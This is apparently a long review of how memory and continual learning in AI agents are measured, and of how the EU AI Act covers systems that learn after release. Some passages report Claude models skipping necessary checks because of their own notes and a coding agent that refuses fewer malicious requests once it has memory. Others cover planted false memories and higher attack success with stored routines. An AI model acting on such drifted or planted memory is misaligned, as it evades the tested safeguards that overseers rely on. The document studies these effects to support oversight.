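Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, separated these effects using 174 questions about a Formula 1 database that didn't change. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Luna found its way around the database much faster, needing about one query per question, compared with more than four when it started afresh. It answered 74 questions correctly, up from 65 to 67 in three runs without memory. The cost rose from about $4.50 to $9.92 because the model had to process a growing history. The stronger GPT-5.6 Terra improved more, from 63 correct answers to 87, at three times the cost. Bajaj ran each model only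 once with its full history, so the differences in accuracy are less certain than the drop in queries.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, also found that experience mostly saved time. They had five coding agents build prediction models for a series of related datasets, usually with 30 minutes for each. Their main measure is the average, over the time allowed, of the best score so far:

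$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

Here $B$ is the time limit, and $r_j$ is the score of the solution submitted at time $t_j$. The score counts as zero before the first submission. If an agent submits a solution worth 0.8 after 5 minutes and never improves on it, $U$ is 0.67. If it submits the same solution after 15 minutes, $U$ is 0.40.

On this measure, experience helped all five agents, by 3 points for GPT-5.4 and up to 21 for Kimi K3. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led by an average of 24 points. By the end, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five still beat their stateless versions. Whether these agents count as having learned therefore depends on whether the user cares about a quick answer or the best final one.

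### Memory within a single game

The information a system keeps during a task also matters, even when the system clears everything between tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, multi-level puzzle games with no instructions. The official test software showed the model its past moves and brief notes but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. When the history grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest part.

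OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the company kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

This improvement is carry-over within a task. The model could use what it had worked out on one level when it reached the next, but it wasn't drawing on lessons from other games. The result therefore doesn't measure whether the model gets better from one game to the next, though it shows that a low stateless score may reflect what the test software discards. Discarding that information could also distort gain, because an agent that keeps losing its plans within a task will have an unusually low baseline.

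The effect is still large in a newer model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports both kinds of result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers settings like preserved reasoning fair if they are available to all customers and the developer didn't design them for the benchmark.

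### Training a model to learn from experience

Developers can also train a model to make better use of experience. *MetaExp* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) generated 1,000 families of five related tasks. Half the families kept the same tools but changed the problems, while the other half shared a general procedure but used different tools and data. A stronger model worked through the families, writing and revising skills after each task and using them on later tasks. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-122B on 4,956 records of this work. They discarded the skills themselves, so Qwen kept only what it had learned about writing and using them.

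After this training, the weights stayed fixed. The model started with an empty memory store and worked through 40 spreadsheet tasks, receiving feedback from an automatic checker after each one. At several points, the researchers froze a memory snapshot and tested it on the same 350 held-out tasks. They write $S(k)$ for the score after $k$ tasks of experience, and report the starting score $S(0)$ separately from the change:

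$$\Delta(k) = S(k) - S(0)$$

| Model | No experience | After 10 tasks | After 40 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 68.9% | 67.7% | 66.7% | −2.2 |
| The same model after MetaExp training | 65.0% | 72.9% | 73.5% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 76.0% | 72.9% | 74.3% | −1.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.3% | 89.5% | 89.4% | +1.1 |

The trained model would score 3.9 points below the original on a stateless test, but after 40 tasks it was 6.8 points ahead. Initial ability and the ability to improve are therefore separate, and a stateless test measures only the first. GLM-5.2 was by far the best at the start but barely improved. This is only partly because it had less room to improve, since its normalised gain was 9%, compared with 24% for the trained model.

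The 8.5-point gain overstates the benefit of training, because part of it made up for the trained model's lower starting score. The trained model finished 4.6 points above the original model's score without experience. With three runs each, the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but the two models' scores clearly moved in different directions. The trained model also used its stored skills far more often than the original.

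*Continual Learning Bench* reports a similar case in models that had no special training. Without experience, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.09 on the database questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.16. With their full histories, both reached 0.38.

Li and colleagues checked whether the model had just learned about spreadsheets and similar work in training. They trained another version without any of the software, finance and business tasks. It still improved from 62.7% to 72.0%, so the improvement doesn't depend on training with closely related tasks.

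The ability to improve still varies with the kind of work. On tasks that involved moving information between office applications, the trained model's success rate rose from 14.5% to 29.3%, about twice the original model's gain. On investment banking tasks, the trained model's rate fell by 2.5 points while the original model's rose by 3.7. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to skills that the trained model had drawn from particular cases and applied too widely. To find out how a model will change with use, a developer therefore has to test it on the kind of work its customers will give it.

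## Tracking what is kept and lost over time

An average score can stay level while an agent gains some abilities and loses others. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 test tasks after its first ten tasks of experience, and 70 again after forty. It may have passed the same 70 both times, or learned 20 new ones and lost 20 old ones. A tester has to follow individual tasks and retest old ones to tell these cases apart, which the gain measure in the previous section doesn't require. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways.

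### Backward transfer and forgetting

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, built a benchmark called SeqMem-Eval around measures from research on models whose weights change. Write $A(x, M)$ for the result of task $x$ with store $M$, which is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The agent first attempts task $x_\tau$ with store $M_\tau$. After $t$ updates, the tester gives it the same task again. Backward transfer is the average change over a stream of $T$ tasks:

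$$\mathrm{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[A(x_\tau, M_{\tau+t}) - A(x_\tau, M_\tau)\right]$$

Forgetting compares the later result with the best result up to that point:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\max_{\tau \le s \le \tau+t} A(x_\tau, M_s) - A(x_\tau, M_{\tau+t})\right]$$

Take a task that the agent fails at first, solves five updates later and fails again after ten. The first and last results are both 0, so its net transfer is 0. Its best result was 1, so its forgetting is 1. This is task A in a hypothetical set of five:

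| Task | First attempt | After 5 updates | After 10 updates | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | Solved | Failed | 0 | 1 |
| B | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| C | Solved | Failed | Solved | 0 | 0 |
| D | Failed | Solved | Solved | 1 | 0 |
| E | Solved | Solved | Failed | −1 | 1 |

The agent solves two of the five tasks at the start and two at the end, so average transfer is zero. Average forgetting is 0.4, because the agent once solved tasks A and E but no longer can.

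Dong and colleagues ran eight memory setups on streams of programming, mathematics, engineering, physics, software-tool and household tasks. With the small model Qwen3-8B, backward transfer was often positive soon after a task but then fluctuated or faded. Forgetting generally grew with the number of later updates.

The set-up with the largest gains in accuracy was a version of ExpeL, the method that keeps a running list of insights, with up to three tries at each task. It led on all six streams, but much of its lead came from the extra tries:

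| Set-up with Qwen3-8B | Engineering stream | Engineering, held-out | Household stream | Household, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50.3% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 75.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.5% | 53.1% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| G-Memory (a graph of tasks and insights) | 51.5% | 57.3% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| ExpeL, one try | 53.6% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| ExpeL, up to three tries | 67.2% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 62.5% |

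On the engineering stream, ExpeL with three tries beat the plain model by 17 points. On held-out engineering questions, with one try each, its final memory store added about 4 points. On held-out household tasks, every memory set-up did worse than no memory, but there were only 24 tasks, so each one counts for about 4 points.

G-Memory also raised accuracy on every stream, by 1 to 16 points, and ranked relatively well on retention. A simpler method, which shows the model only its latest three or ten tasks, raised accuracy by a few points on most streams but could show negative transfer once a task dropped out of that window.

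Dong and colleagues trace one loss in detail. ExpeL could keep only 20 insights, so when the engineering stream moved from heat and thermodynamics to electrical engineering, newer insights pushed out the older ones. At nine points in the stream, the researchers gave the agent the same held-out question about steam condensing in a pipe. It answered correctly at four of the first five points, when the store still held between one and six insights about heat. At the last four points, the store held none, and every answer was wrong. Losing these insights is the most likely cause, because the search for similar past solutions still worked. But the agent also failed once when it had six of them, and the researchers don't report restoring them to see whether the agent would answer correctly again.

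Chance alone can make the forgetting measure rise. For example, an agent might solve every task half the time, whatever is in its store. If the tester checks each task twice, the agent will solve it and then fail it 25% of the time, which counts as forgetting. With five checks, it will fail the last one after at least one success 47% of the time. Longer intervals include more checks, so measured forgetting grows even though the agent has lost nothing. Real agents are more consistent than this, but Dong and colleagues ran Qwen at a setting that makes its answers vary, and they don't estimate how much of the rise comes from chance. Backward transfer doesn't have this problem, because lucky and unlucky changes cancel out on average.

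### Switching the store off

One remedy is to give the same tests to an agent that has nothing to forget. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in EvoPathBench, where agents trade in a simulated market modelled on data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each stream has five learning tasks. After each task, the agent learns how well it did and may update its store. The researchers test a frozen snapshot of the store on held-out tasks before the first learning task and after every update.

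Researchers compare each result with that of an agent that went through the same stream of tasks without a store. They also repeat the test with the learning agent's store switched off. Since the weights are fixed, an agent with its store off should behave like one that never had a store, so the two comparisons should agree apart from chance.

The benchmark has three types of stream. In the repetition streams, the agent gets five tasks of one kind, such as markets with a lasting trend. The researchers then test it on new markets of that kind and on shifted ones, with changes to the opponents or to how the agent sees the data. In the unrelated-learning streams, the agent gets two tasks of one kind and then three of other kinds, and the researchers test the original skill before and after those three. In the changed-rule streams, a pattern holds for three tasks and then reverses for two.

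The table compares two methods. SkillOpt, the instruction-editing method from the simulated bank, keeps an edit if it raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. SkillBoost, Lin and colleagues' own method, writes several new versions of its instructions and keeps the best one, as long as it doesn't do worse on too many of the validation tasks. Scores are trading returns after costs and penalties, in the benchmark's own units.

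| | No store | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on similar markets | 0 | +0.76 | +1.60 |
| Gain on shifted markets | 0 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Score with store on, minus score with it off | – | −0.03 | +1.24 |
| Runs that got worse after unrelated learning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Average loss over all runs | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| Average loss in the worst tenth of runs | 7.46 | 12.67 | 5.80 |

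Of the nine methods that carried experience forward, seven beat the agent without a store on similar markets. All seven gains shrank on shifted markets, and four of the seven methods scored below that agent. Switching off SkillOpt's store barely changed its score, so even its gain on similar markets may be largely due to chance.

After unrelated learning, SkillOpt got worse slightly less often than the agent with no store, but its worst losses were much larger. The worst tenth of runs accounted for 87% of SkillOpt's total loss. SkillBoost's average score on the original skill rose by 0.86, although its score fell in about a fifth of the runs. A company that deploys one agent gets only one of these runs, so it can't tell from the average whether its agent lost a skill.

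Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of runs, but much of this pattern must come from chance in the model's trading decisions. The agent without a store had nothing to forget, yet its losses were almost as concentrated, with 81% of the total in the worst tenth of runs. SkillOpt's worst losses were 70% larger than that agent's, which is better evidence of harm.

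When the rule changed, no method adapted reliably. SkillBoost improved after the first task under the new rule and lost most of that improvement after the second. SkillOpt got worse and then recovered. None of these effects was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

SkillBoost's protection against forgetting once led it to reject new instructions that raised the score on the first task after the change by 12.1 but lowered the average on three earlier tasks by 2.9. With only four tasks to check, a worse result on one was enough for rejection. Keeping the earlier scores would have meant keeping a rule that no longer held. The forgetting formula has the same limitation, since it counts any lost success as harm. For example, an agent that stops using an outdated price column will start to fail old questions whose answer key still has the old prices.

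Checking each update before saving it has limited benefit. In a separate experiment, stricter checks halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then missed a better update 16.5% of the time. Validation results agreed with held-out tests in only about 56% of cases with or without the stricter checks, so those checks seem to have worked mainly by letting fewer updates through.

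### Four kinds of ageing

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tracks stored facts instead of skills. Facts are simpler than skills, but a researcher can plant one in a conversation and follow what happens to it. In the paper's benchmark, AgingBench, an assistant has 50 conversations with a simulated user, totaling about 122,000 tokens. The user mentions a set of facts in the first eight conversations, and the researchers ask about them at ten points from then on. A program compares each answer with the correct one, so no language model has to judge.

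They distinguish four kinds of ageing. In compression ageing, a detail such as the user's favourite skincare brand disappears when the model writes or rewrites its notes. In interference ageing, the fact is still in the store, but similar facts make it harder to retrieve. For example, the user's library number is 46912, and later conversations mention those of an uncle, a cousin and others. In revision ageing, the assistant gives an outdated answer after a fact changes, such as where the user works. Maintenance ageing follows a change to the system, such as a new model taking over the notes.

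These are the results for the first three kinds with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models:

| Memory design | Facts missing from the store at the end | Accuracy drop on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Summary, rewritten every time | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Latest conversation kept, older ones summarised | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
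| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| SimpleMem (extracted facts, with search) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |

The raw store kept everything, but the assistant often retrieved outdated details or details about someone else. The summaries reflected changes better but lost facts that had never changed. Some of that loss comes from the test, because Zhu and colleagues limited each summary to about 2% of the length of the text it replaced.

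As they conclude, no memory design does best on every kind of ageing, but the notebook and SimpleMem did well on all three kinds here. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook lost only 1% of the facts, accuracy on the remaining facts dropped by 3 points, and the model gave an outdated answer for 4% of changed facts. So a good design with a recent model aged very little over 50 conversations. With the much older GPT-4o mini, the same notebook lost 76% of the facts. In one run, the model deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five.

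Some questions stay hard even for an assistant that can see the full history. In longer histories, the researchers asked how many times a detail had changed. With the full history available, GPT-6 Luna answered 92% of these questions correctly when the detail had six versions, but only 6% when it had 30. It could still give the current version 83% of the time.

### Finding the faulty step

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the memory system failed. The model may never have written the fact down, the search may have missed it, or the model may have had it in its input and misused it. To find out, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. In the first, the system works as usual. In the second, they replace its search with a perfect one, which returns every stored item containing the right answer or a competing answer. In the third, they bypass the store and give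 the model the relevant passages from the original conversations.

If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

$$\text{retrieval error} = A_2 - A_1, \quad \text{writing error} = A_3 - A_2, \quad \text{use error} = 1 - A_3$$

Suppose an assistant answers 60% of questions correctly as usual, 75% with perfect search and 95% with the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 15 of its 40 points of error, writing for 20 and use for 5, so better search could remove at most 15 points.

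In one case, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app works with StarlingBank. The researchers asked seven memory systems which bank the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank. Perfect search of their stored memories corrected three. The other three needed the original passages because their stored memories no longer connected ZephyrBank with the user's app. One had kept the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

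The test tends to understate errors of use because it gives the model the original passages without the other text a normal search returns. After 50 conversations, models misused these passages 2% to 3% of the time. When the researchers mixed the same passages into what the model would ordinarily have seen, the error rate rose to 20% for one system, Mem0, but stayed at 2% for search over raw conversations.

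Direct questions also make memory look better than it is in ordinary use. The assistant got the name of the user's current nutritionist wrong more often when researchers asked it to draft an email to the nutritionist than when they asked who the nutritionist was. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and the assistant asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

### Replacing the model that maintains the store

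Companies replace their models regularly, and the new model then takes over a store of notes that the old one wrote. After the 30th of 50 conversations, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the notes. They kept the original model for answering questions and compared each run with one without a replacement. The table shows how many more of the facts present after the eighth conversation were missing at the end because of the replacement. A negative number means that fewer were missing.

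| Memory design | GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna to GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook that the model edits | −21 points | +18 | −1 | 0 |
| Summary, rewritten every time | −3 | +24 | +22 | −5 |
| Latest conversation kept, older ones summarised | +7 | −1 | +64 | −4 |

A newer model doesn't always maintain a store better. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in the third design, the store lost another 64% of those facts. Haiku 5.5 also lost far more facts than Haiku 4.5 when it ran this design from the start, so the loss after the switch seems to come from how Haiku 5.5 summarises. Designs that search a store of separate items changed by 3 points at most, because the new model had little need to rewrite old entries. The smaller effects are uncertain. For example, the 24-point loss for the rewritten summary varied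 widely between histories, with a standard error of about 12 points.

In a real upgrade, the new model would usually also answer the questions, and it might make better use of whatever remained. But it would have to be able to use the old store. In the banking experiment, exchanging stores worked well in both directions. Results varied more when Lin and colleagues gave three smaller models instructions that SkillBoost had developed with Qwen3.8-Max. The score rose by 1.96 for Qwen3.8-27B but by only 0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B.

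*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends that operators treat an upgrade as a migration of the memory, test the new model on the old memory store before relying on it, and keep the source history where policy allows. A company whose new model had damaged its summaries could at least rebuild them from that history.

### Task order and chance

What an agent stores depends on the order of its tasks as well as their content. *PATH-Bench* (2026) defines $P_q(H)$ as the agent's expected score on a fixed test task $q$ after a history of tasks $H$, and calls performance path-dependent if $P_q(H)$ changes with the content or order of $H$.

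Lin and colleagues gave agents the same five trading tasks in three orders and measured the gain over an agent without a store:

| Order of the same five tasks | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +5.6 | −0.2 |
| Reversed | −3.9 | +5.9 |
| Shuffled | +0.9 | +0.6 |

SkillOpt is the clear winner in the original order, but SkillBoost ranks first in the reversed order. The comparison covers very few runs, so chance may have exaggerated the contrast. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust rankings from a single order, including most of those in SeqMem-Eval, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Their engineering stream, with its long blocks on one subject, is also close to a worst case for a store that holds only 20 items. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) follows a better practice on a programming benchmark by reporting final scores for five shuffled orders.

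Results vary even when the order is fixed. Lin and colleagues tested one finished SkillBoost store 50 times on each of two held-out tasks. It beat the agent without a store 43 times on the familiar kind of market, but did worse 48 times on the shifted market. A single test would probably have given the right impression of either task, though it could have been wrong about the familiar market. These repeats measure only the random variation in using a finished store. To measure how much the lessons themselves vary, testers have to rebuild the store from the beginning.

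### Many tests of short histories

To measure forgetting exactly, a tester has to retry every past task after every later update. For the 873 questions in the engineering stream, that would take about 380,000 tests, so Dong and colleagues checked only selected intervals. The main EvoPathBench experiments took 1.6 million model calls and cost about 36,000 yuan, or roughly $5,000, at list prices. Writing and revising the stores used only 6% of the tokens, and the rest went on doing tasks and checking the results.

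AgingBench is much cheaper because most of its tests are short questions. Testing one memory system with one GPT model on 18 histories costs from $1 to $18. Testing an agent that works for hours on each task would cost far more. If a developer tested 100 old tasks on ten snapshots, with five repeats and three task orders, the 15,000 runs would cost $75,000 at $5 a run, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model.

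A developer might save money by retesting only the tasks that an update could affect. *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* (Inhar, 2026) measures interference as the expected difference in an agent's behaviour before and after an update. If retrieval otherwise works as before, that difference depends on how likely the agent is to retrieve the part of the memory store that changed. An update to notes that the agent uses for 5% of its tasks should then not affect the other 95%. Selective retesting wouldn't help with a notebook or summary that goes into the model's input every time.

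The histories in these tests are also artificial. EvoPathBench generates its markets, AgingBench plants invented facts in rewritten conversations, and SeqMem-Eval turns ordinary benchmarks into streams. Researchers need artificial histories to know the right answers and change one thing at a time. But the amount of forgetting they find depends on choices such as how many similar facts to plant, so their percentages don't predict how much a particular company's agent will forget.

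Most of the histories are short, too. EvoPathBench allows five updates, and AgingBench covers 50 to 200 conversations. SeqMem-Eval's longest stream has 1,170 tasks, but they are separate physics questions. The 50 conversations in AgingBench's main test all fit into a current model's input at once. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the questions about fixed facts correctly when it had the full text, with no decline over time, so an assistant with a history that short may not need a separate memory store. A coding agent in daily use could pass 200 sessions within a few months, and none of these benchmarks shows what happens to its memory store after that.

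## Oversight after release: EU law and developers' safety tests

A safety test with an empty memory store shows how an agent behaves when it is first used. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and before release it tests the model, the retrieval method, the update rule and the empty store $M_0$. One customer then uses the tool for a year, and the tool saves lessons from recruiters' corrections. The tool now ranks applicants using the same model, but with a store $M_t$ that nobody has tested. Whether the original approval still covers the tool depends partly on whether remembering counts as learning, a question on which researchers disagree.

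### Does memory count as learning?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The evaluation holds until the next version. If the weights changed with every conversation, the evaluation would soon describe "a model that no longer exists". The post gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant whose users often object to its refusals. Many have good reasons, so over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it.

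The post explicitly excludes memory from this argument. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking the name up. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat memory entries, skills and weights alike as state that carries influence from one task to another. They consider an agent that writes or revises its own state a central case, and one that only searches a fixed set of documents a borderline case. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when a system stores a passing remark and later treats it as established knowledge.

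The Oxford post's premise that "every interaction starts fresh" is true of the weights but not of current products, since ChatGPT and Claude Code both carry notes between sessions. Something close to the post's example of weakening refusals has also happened with memory alone. The Claude models that Liang and colleagues studied skipped necessary checks because of their own notes, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had memory.

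A better argument for separating the two is that stored text reaches the model as input, so a tester who tried enough prompts before release could in principle find any behaviour it might cause. A change to the weights can produce behaviour that no prompt would have drawn from the original model. But in practice there are far too many possible stores to try, and few testers would think to put three sensible lessons about household chores before a request to shut a lit candle in a cabinet. The argument also fails for latent memory, because its vectors need not match any text that a tester could type.

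The post is partly right about repair. Emptying the memory store restores the tested system exactly, provided no other part of the system has learned. But a developer can also undo changes to the weights by going back to an old copy. Memory's advantage over weights is that an operator can remove one item and keep the rest, though this works less well once the system has used that item to write others.

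Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour, but the size of the change varies a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every misleading history in Liu and colleagues' test, and ReasoningBank made Li and Zhu's banking agent more useful without making attacks more successful. Kasneci and Kasneci say their article doesn't estimate how common such failures are. So accumulated memory is a good reason to repeat a test, but it doesn't prove the old result wrong. Memory should count as learning in deciding how long a test stays valid.

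This also limits the Oxford post's proposal to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal still exist. In a model with fixed weights they always will, so the check would pass even if the agent refused half as often, unless the tester also checked whether those mechanisms become active when the stored lessons are in the input.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

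The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning after release, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Most of the coding assistants and shop agents in the experiments above would fall outside both groups, but the hiring tool is covered because it is used for recruitment.

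Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring tools and most other Annex III systems carry out this check themselves.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
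| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, security, and measures against feedback loops | The same dates |
| 43(4) | A new assessment after a substantial modification | 2 August 2026 |
| 72 | Monitoring after release, under a written plan | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the later dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. It also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so Articles 43 and 72 probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although they formally apply already.

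Systems on the market before the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New lessons change what a tool does, but arguably not its design. If courts agree, a private employer's hiring tool bought in November 2027 could keep learning for years without coming under these rules.

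### Is a growing store "continued learning"?

None of these official texts mentions memory stores, but their general wording favours including them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change in use, so that it may give different results "for the same inputs". This definition is based on behaviour and does not mention weights. The guidelines are about the system, which includes the store, so an applicant who sends the same CV in January and December has given it the same input. This is true even if the model receives different retrieved lessons each time, which a provider could cite to argue that the inputs differ.

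The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that rewrites its own ranking rules fits that description closely, while one that saves an applicant's phone number fits it poorly. The recital also mentions changes to "the algorithm", which might suggest a narrower meaning, but Article 43 itself refers to changes to the system and its performance. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

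### When learning becomes a substantial modification

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank paper with input from Apple, Microsoft and other members, sets out the legal test for a substantial modification. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

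CERRE reads this exception as covering changes caused by users' interactions if the provider anticipated and assessed those changes and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that reading, the hiring company would have to describe what its tool may store and how far its rankings may move, not just state that the tool will improve with use. For instance, it could set a maximum difference in rejection rates between men and women with similar qualifications.

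A test with an empty store is then a poor basis for the approval. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, an unofficial copy, the provider must have "assessed" the changes as well as planned them. A test at $M_0$ assesses none of those changes. To rely on the exception, a provider would probably have to build and test some realistic full stores before release as well. This is an inference from the wording, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

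Providers might therefore want memory to count as learning. They would have to control feedback loops, but they would also gain an explicit exception for planned changes.

It is less clear who is responsible when a customer's ordinary use takes the system outside its limits. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. But a recruiter who corrects a ranking hasn't decided to modify the system. CERRE sees a similar gap when a general-purpose agent starts doing high-risk work by itself, because the rule was written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose. If the customer did become the provider, the European Union's amended rules would generally require the original company to share its documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing.

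### Feedback loops, logs and monitoring

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires providers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This describes a memory store almost literally, since the agent's past output becomes part of its later input. Suppose the hiring tool ranks people with career breaks slightly too low, so recruiters interview and hire fewer of them. The tool then records that such applicants rarely get hired and writes a lesson to rank them even lower.

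Errors can feed back in this way without being biased. Xiong and colleagues' agents, for example, repeated their own stored mistakes. The same article separately requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, which would probably cover those cases. It also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use and to keep its performance consistent throughout its life. An accuracy figure measured with an empty store could be too high or too low after a year of use.

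Article 15's general security rule seems broad enough to cover a false memory planted by an outsider, because it requires resilience against anyone who exploits a weakness to alter the system's outputs. The article also lists attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, but a planted memory is not strictly either of these.

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but it doesn't specify that they must include memory. A log of rankings alone couldn't show that a lesson had changed them, so a useful log would also record each write to the memory store and each item retrieved. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a lesson written in January may still affect applicants in October, after the record of how it arose has been deleted.

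The official text comes closest to the problem in its provisions on monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page gives the risks from systems that continue to "learn" as one reason for requiring such monitoring. The Commission still has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then, on quality management, and that the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for how often to retest a system with a full store.

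### What developers' safety results need to state

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety results with their models in documents often called system cards. If customers will use a model with memory, readers need to know whether memory was on during the tests, what the store contained and whether the developer repeated the tests after a period of use. The contents matter because an agent with an empty store has nothing to retrieve, so its results will be much the same as with memory off.

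In Zhao and colleagues' web tests, GPT-4o's attack success rate was clearly higher with a store of harmless routines than without one. A report that gave only one of these rates, without saying whether the model had a store, would be accurate but would mislead readers about users in the other condition. If a published report omits this detail, readers can't tell from it what the developer tested privately.

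Developers also test new versions on real users. CERRE describes public sites where people compare models, private previews for selected customers, and experiments in live products that randomly give some users the new version. The live experiments could include people with a year of stored history. But if both groups keep their memories, the comparison measures the effect of the new model and reveals little about the effect of the memories. A developer could measure the effect of memory by switching it off for a random share of tasks, though users would lose its benefits on those tasks.

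The legal status of such experiments is uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

### Versions and sources

The simplest practical measure is to give each state of the store a version number and keep a copy. Testers can then report the model, the retrieval and update settings, and the exact snapshot behind each result. The experiments in earlier sections support this measure well, since most of their clearest findings depend on comparing saved snapshots. Anthropic's managed agents and OpenAI's Codex already have some of the necessary controls.

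Each item should also have a record of its source. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. A hiring tool might reasonably keep a sentence from an applicant's covering letter but should never follow it as an instruction. After a few rewrites, the sentence may look just like a recruiter's correction if its source isn't recorded.

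Tracking sources also matters for repair. Suppose a recruiter makes a mistaken correction and the tool saves it as record 40. The tool writes lesson 7 from that record, later merges lesson 7 into lesson 19, and uses lesson 19 to rank 60 applicants, whose cases also enter the store. Deleting record 40 leaves the merged lesson and 60 cases that reflect the mistake. If each item were linked to its sources and uses, an operator could at least find them all. The argument for such links is mostly theoretical so far. Repeated merging would also make them less useful, because a lesson merged from hundreds of records has hundreds of sources.

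### When to test again

The Oxford post suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation once a system had moved too far from its tested state. For an agent with memory, a tester could put a fixed set of requests $T$ to a read-only snapshot and calculate

$$d_t = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[v(x, M_t) \neq v(x, M_0)\right]$$

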